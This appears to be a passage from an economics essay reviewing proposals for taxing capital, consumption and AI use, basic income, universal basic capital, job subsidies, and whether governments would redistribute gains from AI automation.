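Suppose longer patents add ten machine workers to the economy of 100 people and 100 units of capital. People's total pay falls from 60 to 57.8. A tax of 0.024 per unit of capital raises 2.4, which is enough to compensate them if the capital stock stays the same. If the tax makes owners hold 5 percent less capital, wages and tax revenue total only 58.9. If they hold 10 percent less, the total is 57.5, which is less than the 57.8 people would get without the tax. The tax can therefore compensate people only if the supply of capital doesn't respond much to taxes.

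### What to tax, and when

In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) separate the normal return on an investment, which is just enough to persuade someone to make it, from any extra, which economists call a rent. If a company would have built a data center for a return of 8 percent and earns 20 percent, a tax on the extra 12 points wouldn't have stopped it. Korinek and Lockwood would tax rents heavily at every stage. In practice, though, a high profit may be the reward for a risk that could have ended in a loss.

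They would rely mainly on taxing consumption as wages shrink, because a constant tax on spending doesn't discourage saving. With a sales tax of 25 percent, $100 buys $80 worth of goods today. If it is saved for a year at 10 percent interest, it becomes $110 and buys $88 worth, which is still 10 percent more. A 25 percent tax on the interest would cut that gain to 7.5 percent. A consumption tax also taxes existing wealth when people spend it.

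A tax on human spending stops working if autonomous AI systems use most of what the economy produces for their own purposes, because the tax doesn't reach that output. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital directly. They compare this to harvesting, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent.

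*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) tests a wider set of proposals under three degrees of automation: AI as a tool, AI that does some essential tasks alone, and AI that does all of them. In its model, production needs thinking, which people and AI software supply, and physical capital, which includes computers and robots. Once AI can do all the thinking, software becomes abundant and hardware limits production, so the owners of hardware eventually receive nearly all income.

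This weakens the case for a "token tax" on the use of AI models. Such a tax could reduce inequality at first, perhaps more than a general capital tax, because so few people own AI companies. But its effect would shrink towards zero along with software's share of income. This result depends on software becoming cheap. If a few companies could keep charging far more than it cost them to run their models, a token tax would remain useful for longer.

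Growiec and colleagues find that two policies do most to reduce inequality under full automation: a basic income paid from taxes on capital, and "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a share of the capital itself. The main proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Depends on the tax behind it | Everyone equally | When payments grow more slowly than capital income |
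| Universal basic capital | Companies that hand over shares, or taxpayers who buy them | Everyone equally | When people can sell their shares |
| Permits to build computers and robots | Companies that build them | Everyone, through a dividend | When builders can move to countries without permits |
| Progressive capital tax | Mainly large owners | Whomever the government chooses | When owners move their capital or save less |
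| Consumption tax | Everyone who spends | Whomever the government chooses | When AI systems use most of the output |
| Wage subsidies and public jobs | Taxpayers | People who work | When human work adds almost nothing |

Growiec and colleagues say that a basic income does not reduce inequality by itself, and that its effect depends entirely on who pays for it. This is true of the absolute gap between incomes, but not of the ratio between them. If one person has 20 and another has 180, giving each of them 100 leaves the gap at 160 but reduces the ratio from 9 to 2.3. The payment also has to keep growing. In an economy that grew by 10 percent a year, a fixed payment would lose 85 percent of its value relative to average income within 20 years.

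A tax on capital income can give people the same incomes as shared ownership of capital. Suppose one person owns 90 units of capital, another owns 10, and each unit earns 0.10. If the government taxes these earnings at 40 percent and pays out the revenue equally, the two people have incomes of 7.4 and 2.6. If a public fund instead acquires 40 percent of each person's capital and gives them equal claims on it, their incomes are the same. But under the tax, the first person still owns 90 units and has a strong reason to lobby for a lower rate.

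A country can share only what its people or its government receives. If foreigners own the machines and the government can't tax them, incomes at home may be fairly equal but low. Growiec and colleagues note that the same is true when autonomous AI owns the machines. Their results give only the direction of each effect, because the model doesn't estimate how large the effects are and includes little about how taxes would change saving.

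### Who bears a tax on capital

To keep wealth from concentrating after full automation, Trammell and Patel favor a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They would tax large inheritances in particular, because people care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves. About half of inherited wealth is money that people didn't live long enough to spend, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing other wealth would.

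Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying the tax. If savers require a certain return after tax, they will build less capital until the return before tax rises enough to cover the tax. Workers then have less equipment and earn less.

How much they lose depends on the elasticity of capital supply. In the running example without machine workers, each person has one unit of capital and earns 0.60. A 20 percent tax on capital income, all of which the government gives to workers, has these effects:

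| Elasticity of capital supply | Capital per worker | Wage | Tax revenue per worker | Wage plus revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| Unlimited | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.59 |

In the last row, Albrecht's case, the tax leaves workers worse off even though they receive all the revenue. In the middle row, which uses the elasticity from the 2030 scenarios, they gain slightly. If the government spent the revenue on something else, workers would lose in both cases.

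Albrecht's argument is weaker for the fully automated economy that Trammell and Patel have in mind. In the earlier example where a machine worker costs 0.75, investors divide their money between machines and equipment so that both earn 61 percent, and the wage is 0.45. A 20 percent tax on both returns leaves that division unchanged, so the wage stays at 0.45. Investors still earn 48 percent after tax, more than the 40 percent they originally accepted, so they keep building, though more slowly.

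Growth would then be slower, as Trammell and Patel accept. Suppose all income comes from capital that earns 20 percent a year, and owners reinvest half their income. The economy grows by 10 percent a year. If the government takes 20 percent of the income and divides it equally among everyone, and they spend it all, growth falls to 8 percent. After 30 years the economy is 42 percent smaller than it would have been. But by then each person receives a yearly payment worth twice the average income at the start, including people without capital, who would otherwise have received nothing.

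These calculations assume that capital stays in the country. Trammell and Patel expect automation to make capital more mobile, because a robot factory doesn't need to be near skilled workers. Higher returns would also let capital shift abroad faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about eight years at a 5 percent return, but in less than a year at 100 percent.

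Governments can pressure tax havens today because the havens have small economies. A haven that attracted most of the world's robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will help governments monitor and enforce a tax agreement. Albrecht answers that a perfect agreement would stop owners from moving their capital but couldn't make them save.

In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a flat consumption tax with equal payments to everyone would not discourage saving. They still want to tax capital, because a consumption tax lets wealth, and the power that comes with it, keep concentrating. The rich might also put off spending until a friendlier government lowered the rate. While most people still live on wages, Albrecht has the better case and a consumption tax looks safer. If wages no longer depend on how much capital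 people own, the argument for taxing capital is much stronger.

### What faster growth would pay for

An AI boom might not solve the government's budget problems by itself. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate how four scenarios would affect US federal debt over 30 years. If AI provides only the small boost already included in official projections, debt would rise from 101 percent of GDP to 175 percent.

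| | Extra yearly productivity growth | Fewer people working | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | +16% | 136% of GDP |
| More inequality | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | +16% | 126% |
| Lost jobs, new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | +16% | 126% |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | +35% | 126% |

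Debt rises in every scenario. In the fourth, AI adds twice as much to productivity growth as in the other three, but the budget outlook is no better than in the second and third because the United States taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues assume a rate of 15 percent on the extra capital income. If the government taxed it at 25.9 percent, the average rate for the top fifth of households, debt would fall to 81 percent of GDP.

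Even these improvements may not last. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points of debt reduction come from spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, pensions that people already receive rise with prices but not with wages. Outside the largest benefit programs, Congress has usually let spending grow roughly in line with GDP. If it did so again, some of the improvement would disappear.

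A basic income would need far more money. Paying everyone $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as all federal spending except defense and interest, and roughly a sixth of GDP. To pay for a basic income of the same relative size in the last scenario, the government would have to take more than 60 percent of the extra capital income. If it instead paid for the program by abolishing existing benefits, money would move from the poor, the old and the disabled to healthy adults without children.

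Public ownership would give the government a share of profits without a tax. Dynan and colleagues think it might be harder to undo than a tax, since a narrow majority in Congress can change tax rates. Companies would also find it harder to avoid, because they usually avoid tax to pay their shareholders more, and the public would be one of those shareholders.

But someone has to pay for the shares. If the government borrows to buy them, it will lose money if they earn less than the interest on its debt. If it takes shares only from AI companies, it has to decide what counts as an AI company. A fund that bought only listed shares could also miss much of the gain, since many AI companies stay private while they grow fastest.

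The government could instead put shares in individual accounts. If people could sell them freely, they might feel like real owners, but some would sell too early or invest badly. The same problem arises with land in a human reservation, and Growiec and colleagues would likewise ban sales.

### Cash or jobs

Cash replaces a lost wage but not whatever else people got from their work. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if jobs give people meaning, subsidizing jobs is better than handing out money. They also note that most retired people live meaningful lives, which suggests that there are good substitutes for work as a source of meaning.

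However, someone who enjoys a job will already accept lower pay to do it, so enjoyment alone doesn't justify a subsidy. Korinek and Lockwood cite a result that governments should tie payments to work only if people fail to take some of the benefits of work into account. Someone might quit, for instance, without realizing how much they would miss their colleagues.

Dynan and colleagues report a survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots doing almost every job better and more cheaply than people. Two thirds thought this would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity, and 21 percent thought it would be mostly good. Asked how people should then get an income, 39 percent chose guaranteed public jobs and 31 percent a basic income. Support for work was much weaker on this second question, falling short of a majority, and few respondents can know how they would feel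 in such a world.

In an experiment in a refugee camp, work improved participants' well-being more than cash alone, and two thirds of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a while without pay. But people in a camp have few other ways to fill their days. In Germany, people who have been unemployed for a long time become much more satisfied with life when they officially retire, although they still don't work. The researchers attribute this to social norms, since nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. If they are right, unemployment could do less harm in a society where joblessness is normal.

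Different policies for supporting work suit different degrees of automation. Wage insurance is meant for people who can find another job, but at lower pay. Under a US program that lapsed in 2022, workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade could get half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year. Studies found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned about the same in the long run.

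If there are too few jobs, the government could make workers cheaper to hire. Abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing someone by about 15 percent. That may be enough when a machine is only slightly cheaper than a person. But if a person needs $30,000 to live and can earn only $1,600 in the market, a wage subsidy would have to cover 95 percent of their income, which is close to a basic income with a work requirement.

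Governments can also create jobs directly, as the United States did in the 1930s. Construction now needs more skill and equipment than it did then, so Dynan and colleagues suggest jobs caring for children and old people instead. Many families can't afford such care, and it needs little capital. Lowering the retirement age would also open up jobs for displaced workers, provided they could do the retirees' work.

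### Would governments pay?

All these proposals need a government that wants to carry them out. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine argue that governments invest in people because people produce taxable income and can threaten a government's hold on power. AI could remove the first reason and weaken the second. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would gain nothing by educating its citizens, and if it taxed those companies to pay a basic income, it might fall behind rival states.

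Like Autor and Kausik, Drago and Laine see a parallel in the "resource curse" of countries that live on oil or minerals. But such countries differ in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research that attributes generous welfare in places like Oman to rulers' fear of revolt, and they expect surveillance and autonomous weapons to remove that fear.

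The most obvious way to share the gains is for workers to vote for redistribution. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that where workers are a majority, innovators who want to keep their position should support it. But each innovator has little effect on overall inequality and gains directly from paying less tax, so they may all lobby against a policy that would protect them as a group.

Drago and Laine accept that democracy can break the curse. Most countries became less democratic after they found oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before its oil money arrived, and its public fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. They worry that few countries are as well governed as Norway, and that gradual disempowerment could weaken even those that are.

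The optimists have some historical support. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, observes that governments responded to major economic changes, though sometimes late, by creating the welfare state, the modern income tax and the value-added tax. But employers and armies needed the workers who benefited from the early welfare state.

Governments spend heavily on retired people, who no longer produce much. This is hard to explain if states pay only for people they need as workers. In the United States, however, voters see Social Security and Medicare as benefits that people have earned by working. Dynan and colleagues think this is why these programs have more political protection than other benefits. Young people who had never had a job couldn't claim to have earned their benefits in this way.

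Korinek and Lockwood recommend setting up public funds and broad share ownership before AI's effects become clear. They also list voluntary promises by companies to share exceptional profits, but companies may not keep these promises once the profits look likely. OpenAI originally planned to distribute its profits above a set limit to the world, but according to Drago and Laine, it was changing its structure in 2025 to remove that limit.
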